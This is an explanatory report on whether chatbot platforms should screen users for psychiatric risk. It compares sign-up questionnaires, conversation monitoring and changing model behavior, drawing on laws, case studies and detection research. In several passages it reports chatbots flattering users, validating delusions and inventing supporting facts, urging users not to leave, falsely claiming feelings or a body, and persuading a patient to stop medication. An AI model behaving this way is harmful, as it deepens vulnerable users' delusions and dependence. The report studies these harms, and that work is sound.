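# Should chatbot platforms screen users for psychiatric risk before granting access?

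## What screening before use would mean, and what platforms do now

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, help with work, study and everyday questions, and many people also talk to them about personal troubles. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are meant to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Around 50% of American adults use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The report also lists delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide among the harms that journalists and researchers have begun to document.

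Clinics often give new patients a short questionnaire about mood and safety, and some clinicians want chatbot companies to do something similar. With pre-use screening, a company would ask users standard questions about mental health before their first conversation to estimate their risk. Most companies instead rely on in-conversation detection, which automatically recognizes signs of distress or illness in what users write.

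### From a questionnaire to a consequence

With screening before use, a new user of a chatbot app would enter an email address and date of birth, then have to complete the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9), a nine-question self-report measure of depression, before the chat window opens. The app might add the C-SSRS (Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale), a structured set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior. Software would score the answers and let the user chat if the score was below a threshold. A higher score would trigger some further step.

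That sketch leaves open where to set the threshold and whether the app should ask once or every few months, since a person who was well in March may be ill by October. A check at sign-up would also miss all existing users unless the company made them answer too. ChatGPT already has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

The largest unanswered question is what happens to users who score above the threshold. The platform could warn them, refer them for help, change how the chatbot responds or refuse them access, and an argument that works for one response may fail for another.

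With a warning, the user reads a short message, such as that chatbots tend to agree with people or that they are no substitute for a doctor, and then continues. A healthy person warned by mistake loses a few seconds, so even a rather inaccurate questionnaire might be tolerable. Supporters have to show that people behave differently after reading the message.

A referral relies more on services outside the app. The company gives the user a helpline number or offers to connect them with a counselor, and may or may not let them chat in the meantime. Whether this helps depends on whether someone answers and how many people the questionnaire refers. False alarms also affect other people, because they take up the time of services that people in crisis need.

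The company could also let the user in but change the product, with less flattery, no romantic role-play, shorter sessions and closer monitoring. Companies can reduce a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users by adjusting its standing instructions and the reward signals used in training, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress. But if the altered chatbot is safer, a supporter of screening needs to explain why only people with high scores should get it, by naming something that it takes away and that most users have good reason to keep. The company would also have to attach the screening result, or at least a setting derived from it, to the user's account.

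The most drastic outcome of screening is refusing access, either permanently or until a clinician approves. Refusal removes any risk the chatbot posed, but the person also loses a tool for work and study, and can usually switch to a competitor's chatbot within minutes. A false alarm harms someone who was never in danger, so refusal is justified only if the questionnaire is accurate and there is good evidence that keeping people out protects them.

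For the legal and practical arguments, access restriction means refusing, delaying or limiting use of a chatbot because of what the company knows or infers about the user. Giving the user an altered chatbot with capped hours counts as a restriction. A warning the user can click past does not, and a referral counts only if the user cannot chat until they follow it up.

### The harms at issue

Screening is meant to prevent three different kinds of harm. In its October 27, 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of each.

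The gravest risk is suicide and self-harm. A person in crisis may confide in a chatbot and get a reply that deepens their despair, or one kind enough that they put off calling a friend or a doctor. After reports connected general-purpose chatbots with people harming themselves, some developers added guardrails, though GAO notes that experts warn some of these may not work. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of these people get worse because of ChatGPT, and the chatbot may help some of them.

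Delusions are fixed false beliefs, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy, often with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", but the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that this is not a clinical diagnosis. A more careful term is "AI-associated delusions", which means delusions that appear or worsen during chatbot use, without assuming that the chatbot is the only cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. A user starts with a mundane task, such as work or homework, then moves on to personal or philosophical subjects and begins to confide in the chatbot. The chatbot validates an odd idea and sometimes invents facts that support it, and the user becomes more convinced. Long solitary sessions and lost sleep make matters worse. One man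 they describe, who had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, began by using ChatGPT for his son's assignment and within three weeks became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. They also stress that an existing or unrecognized illness may drive the heavy use. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Emotional dependence is harder to define, because attachment to a chatbot is not itself an illness. OpenAI's criterion is signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened attachment. Standard questionnaires fit this harm the worst of the three. The PHQ-9 measures depression and the C-SSRS measures suicidal thinking, but neither has a question about dependence on a chatbot or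 about delusions, so a screen for all three harms would need additional instruments.

OpenAI's percentages come from automatic detection based only on what people type, and nobody examined the users themselves. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures a lot, and that its estimates might change materially. One person may also show signs of both suicidal thinking and heavy attachment, so adding the three shares would count some people twice.

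The estimated shares are small, but they represent many people. At the time, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted them into 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. By early December 2026, ChatGPT had grown to about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the weekly numbers would now be roughly 840,000 for psychosis or mania and 1.8 million each for suicidal planning and heightened attachment. But the shares may well have changed, because both the users and the models have. OpenAI's later publications do little to settle the question. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) scores how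 well the models respond in these areas but gives no new share of users affected.

The closest thing to a newer measurement comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations, which Anthropic dates to a single week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation, and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels. Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, appeared in roughly 1 in 300 conversations, and severe attachment in 1 in 1,200. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for "reality distortion", which includes both confirming a user's delusions and fabrication by the chatbot. These are shares of conversations and OpenAI's are shares of people, so the two sets cannot be compared directly, but severe cases are well under 1% in both.

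### Measuring a test when few people are at risk

That rarity matters a great deal for any test, whether a questionnaire or a detector that reads conversations. Four quantities describe how such a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people who have a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of the tested population that has the condition. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it follows from the other three:

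PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the people whom the test flags correctly. The bottom is everyone it flags, rightly or wrongly.

If 50 of 1,000 new users have the condition (a base rate of 5%), a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 40 of them and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 users who would face whatever consequence follows a flag, 40 would have the condition, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 30%. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the condition, the same test would flag 8 of them and 99 others, and the PPV would drop to about 7%.

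The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's own detectors. In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI describes a tradeoff between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity). To catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. By the PPV formula, if the test had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 1 in 100 people flagged would have the disease.

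A questionnaire's PPV depends on which condition it is judged against. Depression is common, so a questionnaire for depression starts from a fairly high base rate. But screening is meant to find people whom a chatbot would harm, a group that is surely much smaller than the number of people with depression and may only partly overlap with them. A questionnaire could therefore have a respectable PPV for depression but a very poor one for harm. OpenAI's 0.15% can't simply be used as the base rate, because it covers what users revealed in a single week and leaves out anyone who kept quiet.

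### What companies ask at sign-up

ChatGPT, Claude and Replika have no psychiatric questions among their published sign-up steps.

*Create a ChatGPT Account*, a walk-through from the online school OpenClassrooms, shows a new user entering a name, a date of birth and a telephone number. OpenAI no longer requires the telephone check, according to its help article *What does phone verification look like?*. Where the law requires it, users must verify their age before they can continue, as OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains; in Italy an outside company called Persona carries out the check. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can therefore make adults prove a personal trait before letting them continue, but it has not used this ability to screen for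 mental health.

Anthropic requires everyone who sets up a Claude account to affirm that they are 18 or over. On a phone or tablet, new Replika users enter a first name, an email address and their pronouns, then choose their companion's gender, 3D avatar, hairstyle, skin tone, eye color and name. None of these steps covers loneliness or low mood, though one would most expect such questions from a companion chatbot. Replika's help pages also invite people who feel down or anxious to talk to their companion at any hour, so refusing access based on a depression questionnaire would turn away some of the people the company invites.

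Three services are too few to show what every companion app does. GAO reports that as of November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, a step that might have led to screening.

Existing safeguards begin after the user starts a conversation. On Claude, a small AI model called a classifier scans active conversations for moments when someone may need support. When it finds one, Anthropic shows a banner that points to helplines or a trained professional, with local services in more than 170 countries. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and steer people toward professional care, moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, and suggests breaks during long sessions.

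In May 2026 OpenAI added an option for ChatGPT users to name a trusted contact. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role. If the automatic system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, which OpenAI aims to have them do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but doesn't include the chat. Users set this up in advance without answering any questions about their mental health, and they can remove the contact at any time.

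## Three positions: screen first, monitor conversations, or change the model

Claude's helpline banners and ChatGPT's trusted contacts act only after a user has typed something alarming. Some clinicians and legal scholars think that is too late, and want companies to assess people before they start or before they turn on the riskiest features. Legislators in three US states and regulators in China have mostly followed the companies' approach, with rules about what must happen when a user shows distress. Researchers at Microsoft would instead measure what the chatbot does, because a company can observe and change the chatbot's behavior but sees little of the user's life. A company could combine all three approaches, and most people who favor one accept parts of the others, but they disagree about which one to rely on most.

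### Screen first

The clinical case for selecting users starts from the idea that an agreeable chatbot affects different people differently. Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University, argue this in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025). (Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by treatment.) They argue that companies build chatbots to hold people's attention, and that chatbots do this partly by validating whatever the user thinks. This gives good support to someone with everyday stress or a mild psychiatric problem. But someone who is becoming delusional needs a listener who questions the belief, and a chatbot that validates by default is bad at that. A suicidal person may find their worst thoughts confirmed. Frances and Ramos conclude that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal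 patients", meaning that these patients should not use them, however safe they are for others.

This gives supporters of screening a reason not to offer everyone the safer version. If validation helps most users, removing it for everyone would deprive them of that help. But Frances and Ramos also want companies to reprogram chatbots to validate less, test them before release, and monitor and publicly report adverse effects. A regulator would enforce the standards, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Effective reprogramming would reduce the need for screening.

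They want a much broader screen than the PHQ-9 followed by the C-SSRS. They call for new instruments to be developed that would "help filter out" people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, grandiosity, fanaticism, strong impulses, violent thoughts, social isolation or a belief in conspiracy theories. The two existing questionnaires cover only suicidal thoughts from this list. Some of the traits are not illnesses. A company that screened for fanaticism would be judging its customers' opinions, and a companion app that turned away isolated people would probably lose many of the people who most wanted it.

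Frances and Ramos call their evidence anecdotal. They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025 for reports of harm involving 30 products. In one case, ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. In another, a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness came to believe that someone had killed his chatbot companion. He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene, and police shot him. Questions about psychiatric history might have identified both people, but would have missed a third, a man with no history of mental illness who became convinced by a chatbot that he was living in a simulated reality. Cases gathered this way cannot show how common such harm is, or how much more often it happens to people with a diagnosis. Frances and Ramos also wrote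 in August 2025 that the big companies had no guardrails to identify vulnerable users, but several have since added some.

Researchers who test therapy chatbots also screen participants before giving them access, and people at high risk are often missing from the evidence. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of studies on depression and anxiety, covered people aged 14 or over who were healthy, distressed or diagnosed with one of those conditions. It excluded people at risk of suicide, people with severe cognitive impairment and people with psychotic disorders, a category in which it included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The review therefore cannot show whether chatbots help or harm the people whom screening is meant to protect. Supporters of screening can fairly point out that consumer chatbots are open to all these people. But the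 exclusions show only that researchers thought these groups too risky or too different to include, not that chatbots would have harmed them.

Researchers in Warsaw made the opposite choice and offered a chatbot called Terabot only to people with schizophrenia, in a study titled *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*. Experienced psychiatrists had confirmed each diagnosis. The patients were stable, in partial or full remission, and on a hospital ward that works to prevent relapses, where they used Terabot alongside group therapy and other treatment. So a diagnosis of schizophrenia does not always rule out a chatbot. The team still assessed people before giving them access, but it used the assessment to match patients with a suitable tool in a supervised setting.

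People can be screened without visiting a hospital. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial of the self-help chatbot Woebot in which researchers recruited, screened and enrolled 160 adults across the United States remotely. But these participants had volunteered for a study, so they had more reason to complete an eligibility check than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

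The most detailed proposal for screening on consumer platforms comes from Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*. They borrow from finance, where a firm has to assess how much risk a client can bear before selling them a risky product. Under their proposal, a provider would assess users before they turn on a high-risk feature, such as a customized romantic companion or highly immersive role-play. The provider would verify the user's age, give them a standardized questionnaire, have them confirm that they had read a risk warning, and look for warning signs in how they use the service. A user or guardian could also submit a medical report. If the report and the questionnaire indicated different levels of risk, the provider would go by the higher one.

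The result would determine which features the user gets. People at high risk with nobody to look after them would have limited access to the most immersive features, or none. Those at some risk but with basic judgment might get time limits or stronger warnings, and everyone else would have the ordinary safeguards. Because mental states change, the provider would retest users whose behavior shifted markedly or who asked for another immersive feature. Users could challenge a result and have a person review it. Dong and Wang insist that the assessment is not a diagnosis, that companies must not use it for advertising profiles or pricing, and that in principle it should not shut anyone out of the service.

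That is much milder than filtering people out, though it still restricts access. One part of the plan is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to exclude anyone. Before offering emotional companionship to a user with an intellectual disability or a mental health problem, the provider would need consent from a contact named by the user or a guardian. Dong and Wang describe the contact as an aid to decisions and not a barrier to entry, but a contact could block entry by refusing consent.

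If platforms tested people only when they asked for immersive features, far fewer users would have to answer the questions, and someone flagged by mistake could still use the chatbot for work or study. But trouble doesn't always begin with those features. The man who became convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough had started with his son's assignment, so a check before romantic role-play would have missed him.

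### Monitor conversations

Supporters of monitoring would rather wait for signs of trouble. A conversation can show how someone feels now, not just how they felt when they filled out a questionnaire at sign-up. With monitoring, the great majority of users, who are in no danger, don't have to do anything extra, and people who find the chatbot a comfort can keep using it. In the opening findings of *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), Washington State legislators acknowledged that companion chatbots may offer benefits such as accessible emotional support, alongside significant risks, particularly to minors. They chose safeguards that detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or emotional crisis.

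Washington's law and similar ones in California and Oregon set a condition for access that the company, rather than the user, must meet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) bars operators from giving people access without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts in what users write. Washington likewise bars operators from deploying a companion chatbot without a detection protocol. Once the company has its protocol, adults in crisis get access on the same terms as healthy adults, without having to answer questions about their mental health.

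One phrase in California's law comes closer to requiring screening. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and a company could argue that asking users the C-SSRS questions is such a method. But the phrase appears in the requirements for reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and the duty to refer someone depends on what that person expresses to the chatbot. Oregon's wording is clearer because it specifies evidence-based methods for "detecting input from the user".

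The laws also differ in which products they cover. California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do, and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that this may include tutors and general assistants that companies don't sell as companions. Oregon's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

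China's rules for human-like companion services took effect on July 15, 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. They apply to services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Users must give their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If the provider later finds someone's life is in danger, it must intervene and promptly call that contact.

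Regulators had considered going further. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft that would have required a human employee to take over any conversation in which the user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in full into Japanese (2026), has no such requirement. The draft also required only minors and elderly people to name a contact, and the final rules extend this requirement to users in general.

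Chinese companion services require users to name an emergency contact before the first conversation, whereas ChatGPT's trusted contact is optional. But they don't ask how the user is feeling. Dong and Wang criticize the Chinese rules because the special protections depend on age alone, so an adult with a serious mental illness gets the same treatment as any other adult.

| Jurisdiction | In force from | What the operator has to detect | What the operator has to do |
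|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Oregon | January 1, 2027 | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Refer the user to the national 988 crisis line, and intervene further if the user keeps expressing such thoughts |
| Washington | January 1, 2027 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer the user to crisis services, through an automated or human response |
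| China | July 15, 2026 | Extreme emotions, danger to life, major financial loss and signs of dependence | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help; in grave cases, intervene and call the contact; for dependence, show reminders that the user is talking to an AI |

The detection duties in the three US laws concern suicide and self-harm. An adult who comes to believe that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to them, but who never mentions self-harm, would not trigger any required referral. China's rules also cover emotional dependence and extreme emotional states, but they do not mention delusions either. A supporter of monitoring could answer that companies can monitor for more than the law requires, and that OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and mania among its users show that at least one does.

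It is less clear what should happen when a user ignores a referral. Oregon requires "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice, but Gluck points out that the law does not define the term, so companies may or may not have to take a more active part. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure won't include people in danger whom the detector missed, so a low count could mean either that few users were at risk or that the detector missed many who were.

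Enforcement differs as well. An injured user in California or Oregon can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while Washington treats violations as unfair business practices under its consumer protection law. China relies on its regulators, who can fine a provider up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for a violation that harms someone's life or health and, in serious cases, order it to stop the service. Singer and Sheehan observe that neither the American nor the Chinese model has been tested at scale.

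### Change the model

Screening and monitoring both require a company to judge a person's state of mind from limited evidence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) argues that harm is the wrong thing for a company to try to detect. Whether an affectionate or flattering reply does damage depends on the user's circumstances, and damage may build up over many conversations. The company's records lack the information it would need about the user's life and how things turned out. They do contain everything the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot is the part of the exchange that the company can most easily change.

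The team chose eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and that a reader can recognize in a single reply. In four of them, the chatbot makes false claims about itself: that it is conscious, that it has a human life history, that it has a body, or that it feels emotions. The others concern its dealings with people:

- It encourages attachment by presenting continued use as meeting its own emotional needs, for instance by asking the user not to leave.
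- It presents itself as better than human relationships or as a replacement for them.
- It promises to take the user's side whatever the evidence.
- It helps the user to spy on someone or expose their private information.

To build a detector, the researchers first wrote a fixed definition of each behavior, with exceptions. For example, a chatbot may discuss theories of consciousness as long as it does not claim to be conscious. Software then generated prompts designed to provoke each behavior, including conversations of up to six turns, and ran them mainly on three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. This produced 47,062 usable responses. A separate language model classified each response three times for each behavior, and the majority result became the label. Even with these prompts, only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 selected labels and agreed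 with about 92% of them.

The best detector works in two stages. A small statistical model checks every response and flags likely cases, using a threshold loose enough that it misses few real ones. A large language model then examines only the flagged responses, and the system records a behavior if both models agree. On responses held back for testing, the detector had a precision (PPV) of 0.86 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviors, so about one flag in seven was wrong and it missed about a quarter of the cases. It did worst on claims of emotion. The first stage also reduced calls to the large language model by 73%.

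Akpinar and colleagues had made positive cases more common in the test set than in ordinary use. As with questionnaires, a larger share of flags could be wrong where the behaviors are rare. In a sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the detector flagged 1.5%. That result is puzzling because the language model alone flagged only 0.4% of the same replies, and the two-stage system is supposed to flag only replies that the language model also flags. Since nobody labeled the whole sample, the paper cannot show how many cases the detector missed.

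The researchers also ran it on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations linked to delusions, and it flagged 14.9% of the replies. The behaviors came in clusters. Once a chatbot had shown one of them, its next reply repeated that behavior at 3.6 to 7.3 times the overall rate. Encouraging attachment was the most persistent. A company that looked for repeated behaviors would learn more than one that counted single replies. But the clustering doesn't establish that the chatbots caused anyone's delusions, since a user who is already deluded may keep steering the conversation back to the same theme.

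The detector is least certain about companion chatbots, the products in which these behaviors matter most. In a sample of flagged replies from Replika conversations that users had posted online, about 76% of the flags were right, with a wide margin of error. Role-play caused much of the difficulty. The language model often flagged stage directions, such as a companion "taking" the user's hand, as claims to have a body, and the researchers had left explicit role-play out of their training material.

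A mistaken flag does less damage here than in the other two approaches, because it counts against a model and no user loses access or receives a worrying message. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a detection is not evidence that a particular user has come to harm, and that nobody should use detections to judge specific users or conversations. A company might well be tempted to do so, for example by marking every account with many flagged replies as belonging to a vulnerable person. It would then be screening users again, based on what the chatbot had said to them.

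The paper provides a way to measure chatbot behavior and leaves the remedy to later work. Companies can already make a chatbot less flattering, but it is unclear whether this would protect people. The researchers chose the eight behaviors partly because each was easy to recognize in a single reply, and they acknowledge that it is not yet known which patterns of behavior predict harm to users.

Others hold this position mainly because of who they think is responsible. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* argues that the core issue is "not user behavior but design and deployment responsibility". It discusses simple rules for every user, such as blocking dangerous topics, capping daily interactions and not simulating empathy. It calls these partial solutions because frustrated users may find workarounds or move to providers without safeguards. People turned away by screening may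 do the same.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services attributes emotional and relational harms to "complex interactions between humans and machines". If harm requires both a susceptible person and a chatbot that behaves badly, a company could prevent it by keeping susceptible people away from the chatbot or by correcting the chatbot. Correcting the chatbot would protect people whom no test would have identified, but it would also affect every other user, including adults who know their companion is a machine and enjoy hearing that it missed them. A chatbot that never claimed to have feelings or a body would be a different product from the one many of them chose.

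Lawmakers have started to regulate chatbots' behavior, but they disagree about how far to protect adults. Washington requires operators to prevent content that encourages self-harm, whoever the user is, and to stop companions from claiming to be human. Its ban on manipulative techniques, such as excessive praise or feigned loneliness when someone tries to leave, protects only minors. China forbids providers from catering excessively to users of any age in ways that create dependence and damage their real relationships. China's rules for adults are therefore the closest of the four to what the Microsoft researchers want to measure, though they also rely heavily on detecting users' distress.

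### Where the positions disagree

Research could settle some of the disagreement:

- Can a company tell in advance whom a chatbot will harm? Screening depends on it, while Akpinar and colleagues doubt that companies have the necessary information even once the conversation is under way.
- Do people in danger reveal more when someone asks them directly, or when they are talking freely?
- Does the validation that harms some users really help most of the others? If it doesn't, companies could remove it for everyone and would have less need to sort people.
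- Do the people whom a test or detector flags end up with better support, or only with less access?

Other questions are moral, and better data would not answer them:

- How many people who were never at risk may a company delay or turn away in order to protect one who is?
- Is it more respectful to ask customers openly about their mental health, or to leave them alone and infer it from what they write?
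- Should adults be free to choose a companion that flatters them and claims to love them?
- When the danger is uncertain, should users have to show that they can safely use the product, or should the company have to show that the product is safe for them?

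## Whether psychiatric history predicts who is harmed

A sign-up questionnaire can protect only people whose answers show that they are at risk before they are harmed. Psychiatrists have good reason to expect that some people's answers would, based on the stress-vulnerability model, which dates from 1977. Under this model, a person becomes psychotic when stress exceeds what their vulnerability lets them withstand. The vulnerability may come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat an agreeable chatbot that is available day and night as a new source of stress, partly because it can make people lose sleep and replace friends who would have contradicted them. The model predicts that psychiatric history matters, but not what share of the people harmed will have one.

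The share of people with a psychiatric history depends on what counts as one. Asking about any past psychiatric treatment identifies far more people than asking about past psychosis. Some of the apparent disagreement in the evidence comes from switching between these two definitions.

### Cases from newspapers and clinics

Psychiatrists at King's College London assembled the best-known collection of cases. *Delusions by design?*, a conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), covers about 15 cases and identifies three recurring themes: spiritual or messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to it. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reported 17 cases, from a preprint. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), the full review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* has 20, all from media reports.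 These are versions of one collection, so adding them up would count the same people several times.

Morrin and colleagues conclude that the evidence suggests chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs, not that they cause schizophrenia in people who didn't have it. This would support screening if the people affected had a diagnosis to report, but they may not have had one. Augustin and colleagues warn that psychiatric histories in this literature often come from the people themselves or from journalists, and that most cases include no structured psychiatric assessment. It is often unclear whether someone had a new illness, a flare-up of an undiagnosed one, or odd beliefs that fell short of a diagnosis, so any division of the 20 into people with and without a history would be rough.

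The way cases come to light also biases the evidence. Reported cases were severe enough to reach a clinic or a newspaper, and nobody knows how many equally heavy users came to no harm. Newspapers probably prefer stories about people who had never been ill, while psychiatric clinics mostly see people who are already patients. Chance also affects which cases are reported. Danish psychiatrists have described a man in his twenties who developed severe mania with delusions during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He mentioned the chatbot when he arrived at the hospital, but staff did not follow up. Its role emerged about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist.

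That man had no personal or family psychiatric history, so questions about his past would not have flagged him at sign-up. He was finishing a master's thesis while several relatives were seriously ill. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks before he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that the literature includes other people with no earlier psychiatric history, as well as people with psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation or disturbed sleep.

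By its own count, the largest synthesis is *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), which presents 35 "cases" and concludes that harm occurred mostly in people with existing vulnerabilities. It is less informative than that count suggests because its table lists publications rather than patients. These include commentaries, ethics articles, an experiment from 2005, and a study in which users of the self-help chatbot Woebot reported a good bond with it. The vulnerabilities include loneliness, adolescence and lack of sleep, which would not appear in most people's medical records.

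Only five of the 35 entries describe a single patient. One, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history, became paranoid after a chatbot's bad medical advice led him to poison himself with a salt substitute, which is a different problem from a chatbot feeding a delusion. The other four had some history, but not the same kind:

- a 41-year-old man had previously had a psychosis brought on by drugs;
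- a 19-year-old man with social anxiety was already in treatment for a first psychotic episode;
- a 56-year-old man had a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt;
- a 26-year-old woman had depression and anxiety.

A question about past psychosis would have identified the first man and perhaps the second. The woman came to believe she could communicate with a dead relative. She had several risk factors but no history of psychosis, according to *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, an article from UCSF, where her psychiatrists work. Before her first episode, she could have reported only depression and anxiety. Her symptoms returned after she stopped her medication and kept using the chatbot, and by then a questionnaire could have found her history of psychosis.

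### What hospital records add

Searching medical records avoids relying on journalists' choice of stories. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found at least one of these terms in 181 of more than 10 million notes, covering 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used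 them for practical tasks.

Everyone in this study was a psychiatric patient, so it cannot show whether patients are at greater risk than other people. It also had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots, so there is no way to tell how many of the 38 would have become worse anyway. Worsening paranoia, for example, may lead a patient to turn to ChatGPT. Staff did not systematically ask about chatbots, and they were probably more likely to record worrying use than harmless use. The 38 cases therefore don't give a rate of harm, and comparing them with the 32 doesn't show that harm is more common than help.

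The researchers acknowledged most of these limits, but public accounts of the study have included stronger claims. In an Aarhus University press release, *New research*, study researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That may be sensible caution from a psychiatrist, but it draws on more than this record search. Fortune (2026) reported that the study shows "increased use of chatbots may lead to worsening symptoms" of delusions and mania. The researchers did not measure how much anyone used a chatbot, and fewer than five patients were in the category that included mania.

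A later study comes closer to testing whether history matters, because it compares patients with one another. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept the 73 who had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI. In 28, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to find recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use.

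| | Psychosis worsened with chatbot use (28 patients) | Harmless chatbot use (17 patients) | Delusions about AI, no recorded use (28 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 17 | 3 | 8 |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 | 16 | 22 |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 | 14 | 22 |

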